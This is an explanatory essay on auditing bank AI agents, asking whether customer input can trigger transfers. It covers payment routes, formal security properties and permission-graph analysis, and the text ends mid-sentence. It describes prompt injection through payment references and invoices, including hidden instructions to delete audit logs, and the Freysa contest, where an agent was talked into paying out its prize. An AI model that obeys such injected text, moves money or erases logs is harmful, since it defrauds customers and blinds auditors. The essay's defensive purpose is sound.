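# Auditing AI agents in banks: how to verify that customer messages cannot trigger transfers

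## Bank agents, payment systems and the people who check them

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text) connected to software that lets it take actions as well as write. Banks use agents to answer customers' questions, search records and write code. Some agents both read customers' messages and have access to account systems, and a few can set up payments. Anyone who vouches for such a bank needs to know whether a message could make the agent send money without proper authority. The answer depends on how agents work, how a payment travels through a bank, and what the people who check banks have to conclude.

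AI agents are already common in finance, but few firms use them to initiate payments. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. According to the breakdown in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents. Some 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to initiate payments or planned to within a year. These figures describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions.

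Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) note in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market study for the non-profit research centre FinRegLab, that people in finance sometimes use "agent" for chatbots that give advice but cannot act. The 80% may include some of these chatbots. The best-known worldwide figure is even less reliable. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of 352 finance firms reported adopting agentic AI, but more than half of those adopters were still running pilots. The firms had also volunteered and assessed themselves, and smaller firms were over-represented.

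### From text to action

A language model can only produce text, and ordinary software around it does everything else. When a customer writes "Did my rent go out?", that software assembles one text from the bank's standing instructions, a description of each tool the agent may use, the conversation so far, and the new message. The model continues this text with a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to another system, such as "read transactions, current account, last 30 days".

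A tool call is text. The surrounding software recognises it by its format, checks that the tool exists and that the details are correctly formatted, and passes the request to the bank's systems with a credential, a digital key that identifies the sender. The software then adds the result to the long text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a reply instead of another request.

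An agent's tools and credentials determine what it can do. A model can write "I have transferred £5,000" without moving any money, and if it has no tool that can make payments, nothing it writes will create one. The loop also creates a risk, because every tool result becomes part of the model's input, no matter who wrote the text in it.

Generative models are also probabilistic, as Quick and colleagues explain. They sample their output from a range of likely continuations, so the same message can produce different tool calls at different times. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the model will do the same thing every time, but can still assume this of the software around it.

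### An invented bank with two assistants

A fictional bank with two agents illustrates the problem. The read-only assistant has four tools. It answers questions and opens support tickets, and should never move money. The payment assistant has the same four tools and a fifth, "prepare payment".

| Tool | What it does | Whose words it can bring to the model | Which assistant has it |
|---|---|---|---|
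| Read balance | Returns the balance of an account | Nobody's: it returns the bank's own figures | Both |
| Read transactions | Returns dates, amounts, names and payment references | Anyone who has ever paid the customer | Both |
| Search help pages | Returns the bank's published guidance | The bank's staff | Both |
| Open ticket | Sends a written request to the support staff | Nobody's: it returns a ticket number | Both |
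| Prepare payment | Creates a draft with a payee and an amount | Nobody's: it returns the status of the draft | Payment assistant only |

The term "read-only" is slightly inaccurate, because the assistant can write tickets. Each ticket goes to a staff member who may well have the authority to make payments. A convincing ticket could lead that person to make a transfer that the assistant cannot make itself.

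The payment assistant's extra tool produces a draft, not a transfer. A transfer is any command that moves money out of an account or commits the bank to moving it later. At the invented bank, a transfer should happen only after the customer has authorised the draft. The payment systems behind the tool have to enforce this, because the tool's name does not guarantee it.

### The path of a payment

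Suppose a customer of the invented bank pays a plumber £40 through the mobile app. The payment follows an ordinary route, though the details differ between banks. When the customer logs in, the app receives a session token, a temporary proof of who the customer is. The customer enters the plumber's name, account number and the amount, and the app sends these with the token to the bank's gateway, the entry point for requests from outside. The gateway checks that the token is genuine and still valid. This check, called authentication, establishes who the customer is but does not yet establish that the customer wants this payment.

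The payment service handles most of that second matter, authorisation. It checks whether this customer may pay from this account and whether £40 is within the limits. It checks that the plumber's name matches the account number, and screens the payment for fraud and sanctions. It then requires the customer to approve the payment, typically with a fingerprint or a passcode.

Once it has the approval, the payment service instructs the ledger, the bank's record of who holds how much. The ledger checks that the account has enough money and debits it. The bank then sends a message to a payment network, such as Faster Payments in Britain. The network checks that the message came from the bank and forwards it to the plumber's bank. The plumber usually has the £40 within seconds, and the customer has no simple way to get it back.

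The payment service confirms that the customer agreed to a transfer. The ledger and the network do not check this again, so any request that reaches them without going through the payment service moves money without the customer's approval.

A payment that begins in the chat should enter the usual payment route at the start. The customer asks the payment assistant to pay the plumber, the model proposes a "prepare payment" call, and the surrounding software sends a draft to the payment service. The customer sees the payee and the amount in the app and approves them. The rest of the route is the same as before.

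But banks also make some payments without the customer's approval, by design. When a member of staff issues a refund, an internal system submits it under its own credential, and the payment service accepts it because the bank trusts that system. The service will also accept requests from an agent that holds such a credential. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), from the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), a body of European banks and insurers, gives the example of a customer-service agent with a "refund tool". Someone manipulates the agent into using the tool for a high-value transfer to an outside account. If the tool accepts any account number, the agent can pay strangers, even though the bank never meant to allow that. The EFR proposes that ordinary software outside the model block any refund that changes the payee's account number or exceeds a set threshold.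 Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor if every sensitive request must pass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

### When an agent obeys what it should only read

This kind of manipulation is usually prompt injection, in which an agent follows text as an instruction when it should only read it as data.

In direct prompt injection, the person chatting with the agent writes the injected text. For example, they might tell the read-only assistant that the bank's engineers are running a test and that it must send £1 to an account. This person could be a customer seeking a refund the bank does not owe, or a thief using the customer's unlocked phone. An ordinary request, such as asking the payment assistant to pay the plumber, is not prompt injection, and the agent should follow it.

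In indirect prompt injection, someone outside the conversation places text where the agent will later read it, such as in a payment reference. A standard euro transfer has room for 140 characters of free text from the payer, so anyone who knows a customer's account number can send one cent with a note claiming that the customer has approved a transfer of the whole balance. When the customer reasonably asks the agent what the odd payment was, the agent calls "read transactions", and the stranger's note enters the model's input beside the customer's question.

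Invoices have more room for instructions than payment references do. The EFR gives the example of an attachment with hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. This should particularly worry auditors, because they would use those logs to discover the attack.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Engineers found a reliable way to prevent this by having the program send the command and the user's entries separately. The database sets the structure of the command before it handles the entries, so an entry can contain any text without becoming a command.

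Language models have no equivalent. The bank's standing instructions, the customer's message and the stranger's payment reference all arrive in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the model runs the same calculations over all of them. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to rank the bank's instructions above anything inside a tool result. This makes wrong responses rarer but cannot rule them out, because the markers are just more input and the ranking is a learned tendency that unusual wording may defeat.

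Even perfect labels would not solve the problem. If a customer writes "please pay the attached invoice", the agent has to take the account number and the amount from a document that a stranger wrote. But it must not obey a line further down that asks it to pay a second account. Both lines are about paying, and both come from the same author. The EFR recommends stripping embedded instructions out of documents before they reach the model. This is sensible for scripts and hidden metadata, which have a recognisable form. Filtering plain sentences, however, requires telling payment details from unwanted instructions, which is the same judgement the model was getting wrong.

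### Who checks, and for whom

*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, states that those who deploy an agent, in this case the bank, remain legally responsible for its actions. Several groups check the bank's work, but none has a standing duty to find out whether a customer's message can start a transfer. Each group encounters that question as part of a broader one, which differs from group to group.

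The team that owns the assistant is the first to check it. This team chooses the tools and credentials, writes the standing instructions and runs the tests. It has to conclude, for the bank's management, that the assistant is fit to run and that its controls are in place. The team knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in a favourable conclusion.

For that reason banks keep a separate risk function, which challenges the owners and reports to senior management and the board on whether the remaining risk is within the board's limits. AI has disrupted its methods. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants in discussions with regulated firms in late 2025 argued that traditional model validation could not continue in its present form. Such validation relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is hardly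 possible for a large language model. These participants wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the whole system. This shift helps with the transfer question, since much of the answer depends on credentials and payment checks, which people can inspect without understanding the model.

Internal auditors also work for the bank, but they report to the board's audit committee, so the managers whose work they examine do not control their findings. They assess whether the controls are well designed and whether they worked throughout a period. For the read-only assistant, they would check that its credential cannot reach the payment service and that nobody widened the credential's access during the period and narrowed it again before the audit.

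The material available to the people who check these systems varies a good deal. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered the full version had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT. Legal 500 reports that for highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms. A supplier can vouch for its model, but not for the credential that the bank gave to the agent.

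The external auditor comes from an independent accounting firm and works for the shareholders. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the bank's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to influence the people who rely on them. For larger listed companies in the United States, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls over financial reporting. One wrongful transfer of £40 is far too small to matter for either opinion, but a flaw that lets anyone trigger such transfers from a million accounts could matter a great deal. A clean audit opinion is weak evidence about the assistant, since the auditor may have had no reason to look at it. A bank that wants an outside firm to check whether customer messages can trigger transfers has to commission that work separately.

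Examiners work for the supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank. They judge on the public's behalf whether the bank is sound, well run and following the rules, and they usually keep their detailed findings confidential. They read the internal auditors' work and can ask for more. They differ from auditors mainly in that the supervisor can order changes. If examiners find that the read-only assistant's credential would let it make payments, the supervisor can require the bank to remove that access before anyone exploits it.

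## What it means to say that a customer message cannot cause a transfer

Suppose the manager responsible for the hypothetical bank's read-only assistant tells an examiner that no customer message can cause a transfer. The manager may mean that this has never happened, that the assistant's instructions forbid it, or that the assistant has no means of making a transfer. The examiner may accept the statement but take it to mean a different one of these. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a bank can establish one without learning much about the others.

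### Customer input, transfer and cause

"Customer input" means everything that reaches the agent through a customer's conversation or account: chat, voice, attachments, payment references, names and stored notes. People other than the customer write much of this. A stranger can supply customer input by sending one cent with a note attached, and so can someone who opens an account under a name that reads like an instruction. A sentence that the agent saved in March is still customer input if it returns to the model's input in June. A bank that tests only the chat window has therefore tested only part of its claim that customer input cannot cause a transfer.

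The definition of a customer message has to exclude the customer's approval of a payment. A fingerprint in the app, for example, comes from the customer but goes to the payment service without passing through the model. If such approvals counted as customer messages, the claim that a customer message cannot cause a transfer would be false at every bank where customers can approve payments.

A "transfer" is easy to define, but the bank has to find every command that counts as one. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes the same difficulty with a rule that a program must send no messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending, some of which may be deep inside the system. The invented bank would have to list refunds, standing orders, fee reversals and moves to savings accounts as well as ordinary payments,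 and extend the list whenever it launched a product.

"Cause" is harder still to define. Suppose a customer asks the assistant for a balance, learns that it is £900, then opens the app and sends £900 to a friend. The customer might not have made the payment without the message, so in the everyday sense the message did cause a transfer, but nobody would call this a security failure. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, calls the proper treatment of causal factors in such models "very tricky". The usual workaround is to change only the message, hold everything else fixed, including what people decide elsewhere, and see whether the transfers differ. This makes the claim testable, which is also how a US bank regulator wants the boundaries of agents stated. But the bank must choose whose decisions to hold fixed, and that choice matters a great deal once a clerk acts on the assistant's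 tickets.

### Five things that "cannot" may mean

In its weakest sense, the claim that a customer message cannot cause a transfer means only that no message has caused one so far. A bank can check this in its records if it can trace each transfer back to what triggered it. But the records cover only the messages people have already sent, so they may be clean only because nobody has attacked the assistant.

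A somewhat stronger reading is that the bank has told the agent not to let a customer message cause a transfer. Models usually follow their instructions, so this gives some protection, but a contest in November 2024 showed that it is far from a guarantee. A language-model agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had a tool that could pay it out. Its instructions prohibited any payout and added, "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." Players paid a fee for each message they sent to persuade the agent, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them got the agent to release the whole prize of $47,316.05. The programmer Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives the same numbers of players and messages, puts the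 prize at around $45,000, and notes that anyone could read the agent's instructions and source code.

The agent sent the money even though the developers' instruction never to do so had not changed. The model dates from 2024, and a current one might have followed the instruction for longer, but a bank that relied on instructions alone would have the same kind of protection.

The contest also shows a problem with the third reading, that a transfer is unlikely. One of the 482 messages succeeded, an attack success rate of about 0.2%. If each hostile message succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of one in a million and a million attempts, that chance is about 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably understates the risk. Calling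 a transfer unlikely is therefore of little use without stating how many attempts the claim covers and how hard the attackers were trying.

Another claim is that no transfer can happen without separate authorisation. The model may misinterpret a message, follow a stranger's instructions or propose any payment, but no money moves until the customer approves that payment somewhere the model cannot reach. The strongest claim is that no chain of steps leads from the message to a transfer, whether through a tool, a person or another system.

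Only the claims about authorisation and about paths are guarantees, meaning that if either is true, no wording in a customer's message can make it false. A bank can still be mistaken about either, for instance because it overlooked a refund tool.

### Three exact versions

The two guarantees are still too loose to check. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) recommends four steps: find out what security the people concerned need, write it as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. For the invented bank, three requirements are worth writing down.

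The no-command rule is the simplest. It forbids transfer commands sent under the agent's identity, meaning the credential under which requests reach the bank's systems. In a log that records a sender and a command for each event, no event may combine the agent's credential with a command on the list of transfer commands. The rule works only if that list is complete and the agent has its own credential. If the agent shares a credential with the refund system, the log won't show which of them sent a command.

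Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. This condition holds if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands would not change what the second group sees.

For the bank, the first group is everyone who can write customer input, and what must not change is the list of transfers. Let *c* be the customer input and *s* the state of everything else, such as balances, the time, existing payment instructions and what people do outside the conversation. Let *T*(*c*, *s*) be all the transfers that the bank then makes, now or later. Noninterference requires that for any two inputs *c* and *c′* and every state *s*,

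*T*(*c*, *s*) = *T*(*c′*, *s*).

This follows from the version with deletions. If deleting *c* does not change the transfers, and neither does deleting *c′*, then both sides equal the transfers the bank would have made with no message.

The equation forbids a message from stopping a standing order, delaying a payment or changing its amount, as well as from starting a transfer, because each of these makes the two sides differ. A bank that adopts noninterference has therefore promised that customers cannot use the assistant to cancel a payment, which the bank may not have intended.

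The matching rule requires that every executed transfer can be matched to an authorisation that names the same payee and amount, that the customer gave beforehand, and that had not expired when the transfer was made. No authorisation can be matched to more than one transfer, so the rule forbids an agent from paying twice on one approval. Payment specialists call the binding of an approval to one payee and one amount "dynamic linking". The rule protects customers only if the agent cannot create authorisations itself.

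### What a log can refute

The no-command rule and the matching rule are both safety properties, so a single recorded run can break them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain that the "bad thing" in a safety property must be observable within a finite time, and that nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. If the log shows a £40 transfer at 10:02 with no matching authorisation, the bank has broken the matching rule, even if it returns the £40 at 10:05.

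A log can show that such a rule was broken, but it cannot prove that the rule always holds, because a year without a violation does not rule out one the next year. A bank can also satisfy both rules by making no payments at all, since neither requires that an authorised payment ever goes out. Schneider makes this point about a rule for online sellers. Software that blocks steps can stop a seller from doing anything except delivering once the customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

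Noninterference is different because no single run can violate it. Suppose the log shows that a customer wrote "pay the plumber" on 3 May and that £40 went to the plumber the same day. The message may have caused the transfer, or a standing order may have been due that day anyway. To tell which, an auditor would need to know what would have happened that day with a different message, but the log records only what did happen. A log with no transfers doesn't establish noninterference either, since a different message might have caused one.

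Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties, because they apply to the whole set of a system's possible runs rather than to each run separately. In a system without randomness, two runs show a violation of noninterference if they start from the same state, receive different messages and end in different transfers. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that if a fixed number of runs is always enough to show a violation, one can check the requirement as an ordinary safety property of that many copies running side by side. Testers can therefore start two copies of the bank's test system from the same saved state, send each a different message, and compare the transfers. They can't get such pairs of runs from the live bank, because its balances and clock never return to exactly the same state.

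This also limits what a reference monitor can enforce. Schneider proved that a mechanism that only watches a running system and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, because it cannot observe the runs that might have happened instead. Such a monitor can block a transfer command from the agent's credential, or a transfer without a matching approval. It cannot enforce exactly noninterference, but it can enforce a stricter policy that implies it. If the monitor blocks every route from the assistant to the payment systems, no message can influence a transfer.

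### When the model is random

The equation above assumes that the same message in the same state always leads to the same transfers. A language model samples its output, so *T*(*c*, *s*) may differ between two runs with identical input. The equation then needs a new meaning, and there are two obvious candidates.

One option is probabilistic noninterference, described by Clarkson and Schneider. For the bank, this means that the probability of each possible list of transfers must not depend on which message arrives. This preserves the idea behind the original definition but makes violations much harder to find. Suppose a hostile message triggers a transfer once in 10,000 runs and a harmless one never does. A tester who runs the hostile message 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no transfer and wrongly concluding that the two messages have the same effect.

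The other candidate requires only that any transfer possible after one message also be possible after any other. This is too weak for a bank. A message could raise the chance of a transfer from one in a billion to one in two and still pass, because the transfer was possible in both cases.

Another defect of the weaker standard is that an agent can meet it and then fail it after an update that only removes some of the agent's possible behaviours. This matters to anyone who buys a model from a supplier. Suppose a badly built agent might or might not pay, whatever the customer writes. It meets the standard. The supplier then releases an update that makes the agent pay whenever a message tells it to and never otherwise. The old agent could already have behaved in each of these ways, but messages now completely control the payments. Clarkson and Schneider show that this cannot happen with a safety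 property. If no run of the old system breaks the matching rule, removing some of those runs cannot break it.

The bank can avoid this problem for the read-only assistant if nothing the model writes can reach the payment systems, directly or through other people. The model's randomness then has no effect on transfers, and the original equation holds unchanged.

### Which version fits which assistant

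The read-only assistant should satisfy both the no-command rule and noninterference. The no-command rule is easy to monitor but not enough by itself, because the assistant can still write tickets. Noninterference means that the assistant's conversations make no difference to where money goes, which is what the bank wants.

The payment assistant cannot satisfy noninterference if it pays on request, because the customer's messages then influence transfers. If the customer writes "pay the plumber £40" and approves the draft, £40 leaves the account. If the customer asks about opening hours instead, there is no draft to approve and no transfer. The outcomes differ, so the equation fails. The same is true of any agent that pays on request, however carefully the bank builds it.

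The no-command rule has the opposite defect here, because both the read-only assistant and the payment assistant satisfy it. The payment assistant passes because it only creates drafts, and the payment service issues the transfers. An auditor who checked only this rule would give both assistants the same clean result, even though the payment assistant routinely sets up payments.

An older theory of integrity helps explain what the payment assistant needs instead. Kenneth Biba developed it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military security rules of the time mostly concerned who could read secrets, but Biba focused on who could corrupt information, either directly by overwriting it or indirectly by supplying bad data to a program that others trusted. In his theory, each program and file has an integrity level. At the invented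 bank, the ledger would have a high level and a stranger's payment reference would have a low one.

Under Biba's strict integrity policy, a program may read only from its own integrity level or above and write only to its own level or below. When a program passes information from one file to another, the second file's level is therefore no higher than the program's, which is no higher than the first file's. This is true of every step, so information can never move from a low level to a high one. A stranger's text, which has a low level, therefore cannot influence the ledger, which has a high one, however many programs lie between them.

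The payment assistant breaks this policy when a customer writes "please pay the attached invoice", because it has to read a stranger's document and then help to create a payment. Biba considered two looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to the lowest level it has read. The assistant would be unable to prepare payments after reading a single payment reference, and according to the MITRE report, such a program cannot recover without a restart. Under the ring policy, a program keeps its level whatever it reads, and is responsible for keeping bad data from corrupting its work. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, this policy assumes that programs can process their inputs correctly, which is in doubt for a language model that reads strangers' text.

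The remaining option is a controlled exception that security researchers call endorsement, a deliberate step after which the system may treat untrusted data as trusted. The account number on the invoice comes from a stranger, but the bank may act on it once the customer has seen and approved it. The version of the rule that fits the payment assistant requires every transfer to have gone through this step.

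The rule also preserves part of noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer allow for a conditional form, in which one group has no influence on another as long as some condition holds. Here the condition is that no valid, unused authorisation exists. Under the matching rule, the bank then makes no transfers, whatever the message. Once the customer has approved a payment, messages may affect whether and when it goes out, but not its payee or amount. A newer approach, relative security, is to check whether a system allows any more influence than an agreed reference version of it.

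### Hard cases

Some ordinary banking events do not fit any of this neatly. In the first six rows of the table, hostile text in the agent's input triggers an event the customer did not want. In the last row, a fraudster deceives the customer.

| Event | Violates the no-command rule? | Violates noninterference? | Violates the matching rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a new payee | No | Yes, if a later transfer changes as a result | Only if money later goes to an account that the customer did not approve |
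| The agent raises a payment limit | No | Yes, if a later transfer gets through as a result | No |
| The agent sets up a standing order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent issues a refund | Yes | Yes | Depends on what replaces the customer's approval |
| The agent creates a draft, and another system releases it overnight | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent writes a ticket, and a clerk makes the payment | No | Yes, if the clerk counts as part of the system | Depends on whose approval counts |
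| The customer approves a payment to a fraudster | No | Yes, like any payment on request | No |

Saving a payee's details moves no money, but it can redirect a later payment. Suppose hostile text leads the agent to replace the plumber's account number with a stranger's, and the next month the customer approves "£40 to the plumber". If the approval contains only the saved name, the payment matches the approval and goes to the stranger. The fraud fails if the approval contains the account number and the customer reads it. "The same payee" therefore has to mean the same account, and the approval screen has to show the account number.

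A higher limit is worse in one respect, because the matching rule cannot detect it. Every later transfer still has its approval, but the old limit would have stopped the largest ones. Goguen and Meseguer treat commands that change permissions separately from commands that change data, and they give the example of a policy under which only one designated officer's permission changes take effect. The invented bank could adopt a similar rule that only the customer can add a payee or raise a limit, and only outside the conversation.

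Read literally, the matching rule is too strict for standing orders and refunds. A customer authorises a standing order once and the bank pays it every month, so the second payment would reuse the authorisation. The bank can solve this by letting one authorisation cover a series of payments with a fixed payee, amount, schedule and end date, and counting each payment against it.

Refunds have no customer approval to match, because the money comes from the bank. Without an exception, every legitimate refund breaks the rule, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts. But a careless exception makes the refund tool the easiest way to steal. A sensible substitute is to match each refund to an earlier payment, so that the money can go only to the account that made the payment, only once, and for no more than the original amount.

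An auditor can misread the log of an overnight batch. The agent creates a draft at 15:00, and at 02:00 a scheduled program releases all waiting drafts under its own credential. The agent never issued a transfer command, so the no-command rule holds, but the customer has still lost the money. The matching rule is violated unless someone approved that specific draft. Approval of the whole batch should not count, because the person who gives it has probably not looked at each payee. The bank must also compare the payment with the approval at release, in case somebody edited the draft after it was approved.

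The ticket is the hardest case for the read-only assistant. Suppose a customer's message leads the assistant to write a ticket saying that the customer is owed £500, and a clerk pays it. If the bank treats the clerk's decisions as part of the fixed state *s*, noninterference holds, but only because the bank has assumed that tickets do not influence clerks. Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover systems in which people do some of the work. On that view, the clerk is part of the system, and the claim that a customer message cannot cause a transfer is false. The bank can either withdraw the claim or change the process, such as by forbidding clerks to make payments based on the assistant's tickets. Requiring a second clerk's signature would make a mistake less likely, but the same ticket may deceive both clerks.

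Finally, suppose a fraudster phones a customer, pretends to be from the bank's security team, and persuades the customer to move £3,000 to a "safe account". The customer asks the payment assistant to do it, checks the payee and the amount, and approves. The matching rule holds, so the bank can truthfully claim that no message moved money without the customer's authorisation, even though the customer has lost £3,000. Biba's definition of integrity has the same limit, because a system meets it by keeping to a defined standard of behaviour, however good or bad that standard is. Fraud screening, warnings and payment delays are meant to prevent losses from this kind of scam, and a bank that presents the matching rule as protection against fraud in general overstates what the rule does.

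## Agents with no permission to pay

The simplest way to stop customer messages from causing transfers is to build an agent that cannot make transfers. The invented bank's read-only assistant is built this way, so an auditor can judge it without predicting what the model will write. The auditor must still check that the assistant's credential is as limited as the bank believes, and that no other system will make the transfer on the assistant's behalf.

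### A check outside the model

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that a legitimate user might be hostile and run any program. A model that reads strangers' text calls for the same caution. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the cloud provider AWS advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor and to put the controls where its output becomes a tool call.

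Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which compares each request with a list of what the requesting program may do. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who could change it could make it approve any request. It must also run on every request and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed on the last two counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system therefore had to do the checking itself, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

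Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. In the invented bank, the payment service accepts every refund request from the refund system without checking it, so the refund system needs the same scrutiny as the payment service. So does any program whose requests the refund system accepts without checking.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends the principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens an audit. If three programs at the bank can start transfers, an auditor who suspects misuse has three programs to examine.

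Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it. Mistakes are easier to notice in such a system because they usually block something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions usually lets something through.

Smith (2012) writes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege became a staple of security practice, but complete mediation, the principle of checking every access, "failed to thrive". Even when an agent's listed permissions are minimal, an auditor should still look for requests that bypass the permission check.

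### What the assistant can reach

At the bank, least privilege starts with giving the assistant its own identity. If it logs in as "customer service", it gets all the permissions of that department's staff. The EFR recommends a separate identity for each agent, permissions tied to a purpose, and stricter rules for tools that write than for tools that read.

The assistant proves its identity with an access token, a temporary credential that lists the operations it permits. A suitable token would let the assistant read this customer's balance and transactions and open tickets, and would expire soon after the conversation. The customer's own session token, which developers may be tempted to use instead, would also let the assistant set up payments, because the customer can.

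The tool list should be fixed in ordinary software, and every tool should be narrow so that a policy engine can enforce rules precisely. *Tether* (2026) presents such an engine, and one of its example rules forbids an agent to upload a file that it copied from a sensitive one. The engine can enforce this rule directly when copying, writing and uploading are separate tools. If the agent has one general tool that runs any typed command, the rule only approximates the intention, because the engine receives just a string of text for each action.

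Network separation adds a barrier that does not depend on credentials. If the computers running the assistant have no network route to the payment service, a stolen payment credential cannot be used from those computers. Software can also check that no route exists. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes et al.) describes Tiros, a tool that translates a cloud network's settings into logic and analyses them with theorem provers.

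Finally, the payment service has to check every caller itself, including callers inside the bank. Otherwise, one forgotten network route is enough to let an agent bypass the other controls.

### The confused deputy

Even if all these controls work, money can still move, because the assistant may get another program to make a transfer that the assistant itself cannot make. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to any file in a system folder so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

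The operating system checked the request and correctly found that the compiler had permission. Hardy explains that the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file. The bank's equivalent would be a single-use refund token that specifies one earlier payment and one amount. Staff would issue the token, and the refund system would not pay without it.

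### Finding the hidden path

To look for such paths, the bank can draw its permissions as a graph. An arrow from one system to another means the first can make the second do something. Suppose the bank's records produce the arrows below. For now, the graph includes only software, not staff.

| From | To | What the arrow stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Balance, transaction and help lookups | Requests information |
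| Read-only assistant | Ticket queue | Opens tickets |
| Ticket queue | Back-office workflow | Supplies new tickets for processing |
| Back-office workflow | Archive | Files closed tickets |
| Back-office workflow | Refund system | Requests fee refunds of up to £50 |
| Refund system | Payment service | Submits refunds without a customer's approval |
| Mobile app | Payment service | Submits payments that customers approve |
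| Payment service | Ledger | Debits and credits accounts |

No arrows leave the lookups, because they only return information. The bank should confirm this and not infer it from their names.

The calculation starts with the set *R*₀, which contains only the assistant, and keeps adding every system that an arrow reaches from the set:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*y* : there is an arrow *x* → *y* with *x* in *R*ₖ}.

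The first round adds the lookups and the ticket queue, and the second adds the back-office workflow. The third adds the archive and the refund system, the fourth the payment service, and the fifth the ledger. A sixth round adds nothing, so the calculation stops. The assistant can reach everything in the table except the mobile app, and the dangerous path is:

assistant → ticket queue → back-office workflow → refund system → payment service.

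The workflow is an old program that saves staff time. It picks up tickets in the category "fee refund", reads the account and the amount, and requests the refund under its own credential. This was reasonable when only staff could open tickets. It became unsafe when the bank let the assistant open them too, although nobody had changed the workflow. Similarly, the code of Hardy's compiler was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. A reviewer who looks only at the assistant's four tools, or only at the workflow's code, will miss the path from the assistant to the refund.

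If the graph has no path from the model's output to a transfer, and no arrows are missing, nothing the model writes can lead to a transfer. A path does not prove that an attack would succeed, because the workflow might, for instance, confirm that the bank really charged the fee.

The bank can fix this by giving the assistant its own queue, which the workflow has no permission to read. An arrow from the assistant to the new queue then replaces the arrow to the old one. When the bank repeats the calculation, the first round adds the lookups and the new queue, and the second adds nothing, so the set no longer includes the payment service. Instructing the assistant never to use the category "fee refund" would be a weaker repair, because the arrow to the old queue would remain and the bank would have to rely on the model to follow the instruction.

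Permissions can change, so the bank should also check whether the assistant could gain permission to pay. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could in any way get access to a file. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on. The bank should therefore add an arrow wherever one system can alter another's permissions. If some program automatically grants access when it receives a ticket marked "access request", the assistant may be able to get a payment credential by sending one.

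### Checking every possible request

The table has eight arrows, but a real bank's permissions run to thousands of rules with conditions on groups, amounts and times. Testing sample requests is a poor way to find out what such rules allow. Suppose the payment service has three:

- Members of "customer service" may use any lookup.
- Members of "customer service" may create refunds of up to £50.
- AI agents may not create payments.

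Someone has added the assistant to the "customer service" group so that it can use the lookups. Acting as the assistant, a tester tries to create payments of a thousand different amounts, and the service refuses them all. The tester never tries a refund, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant can issue one.

Automated reasoning covers all the requests at once. For a request *r*, let *L*(*r*) and *F*(*r*) mean that the lookup rule or the refund rule permits it, and *N*(*r*) that the last rule forbids it. The service then allows *r* exactly when

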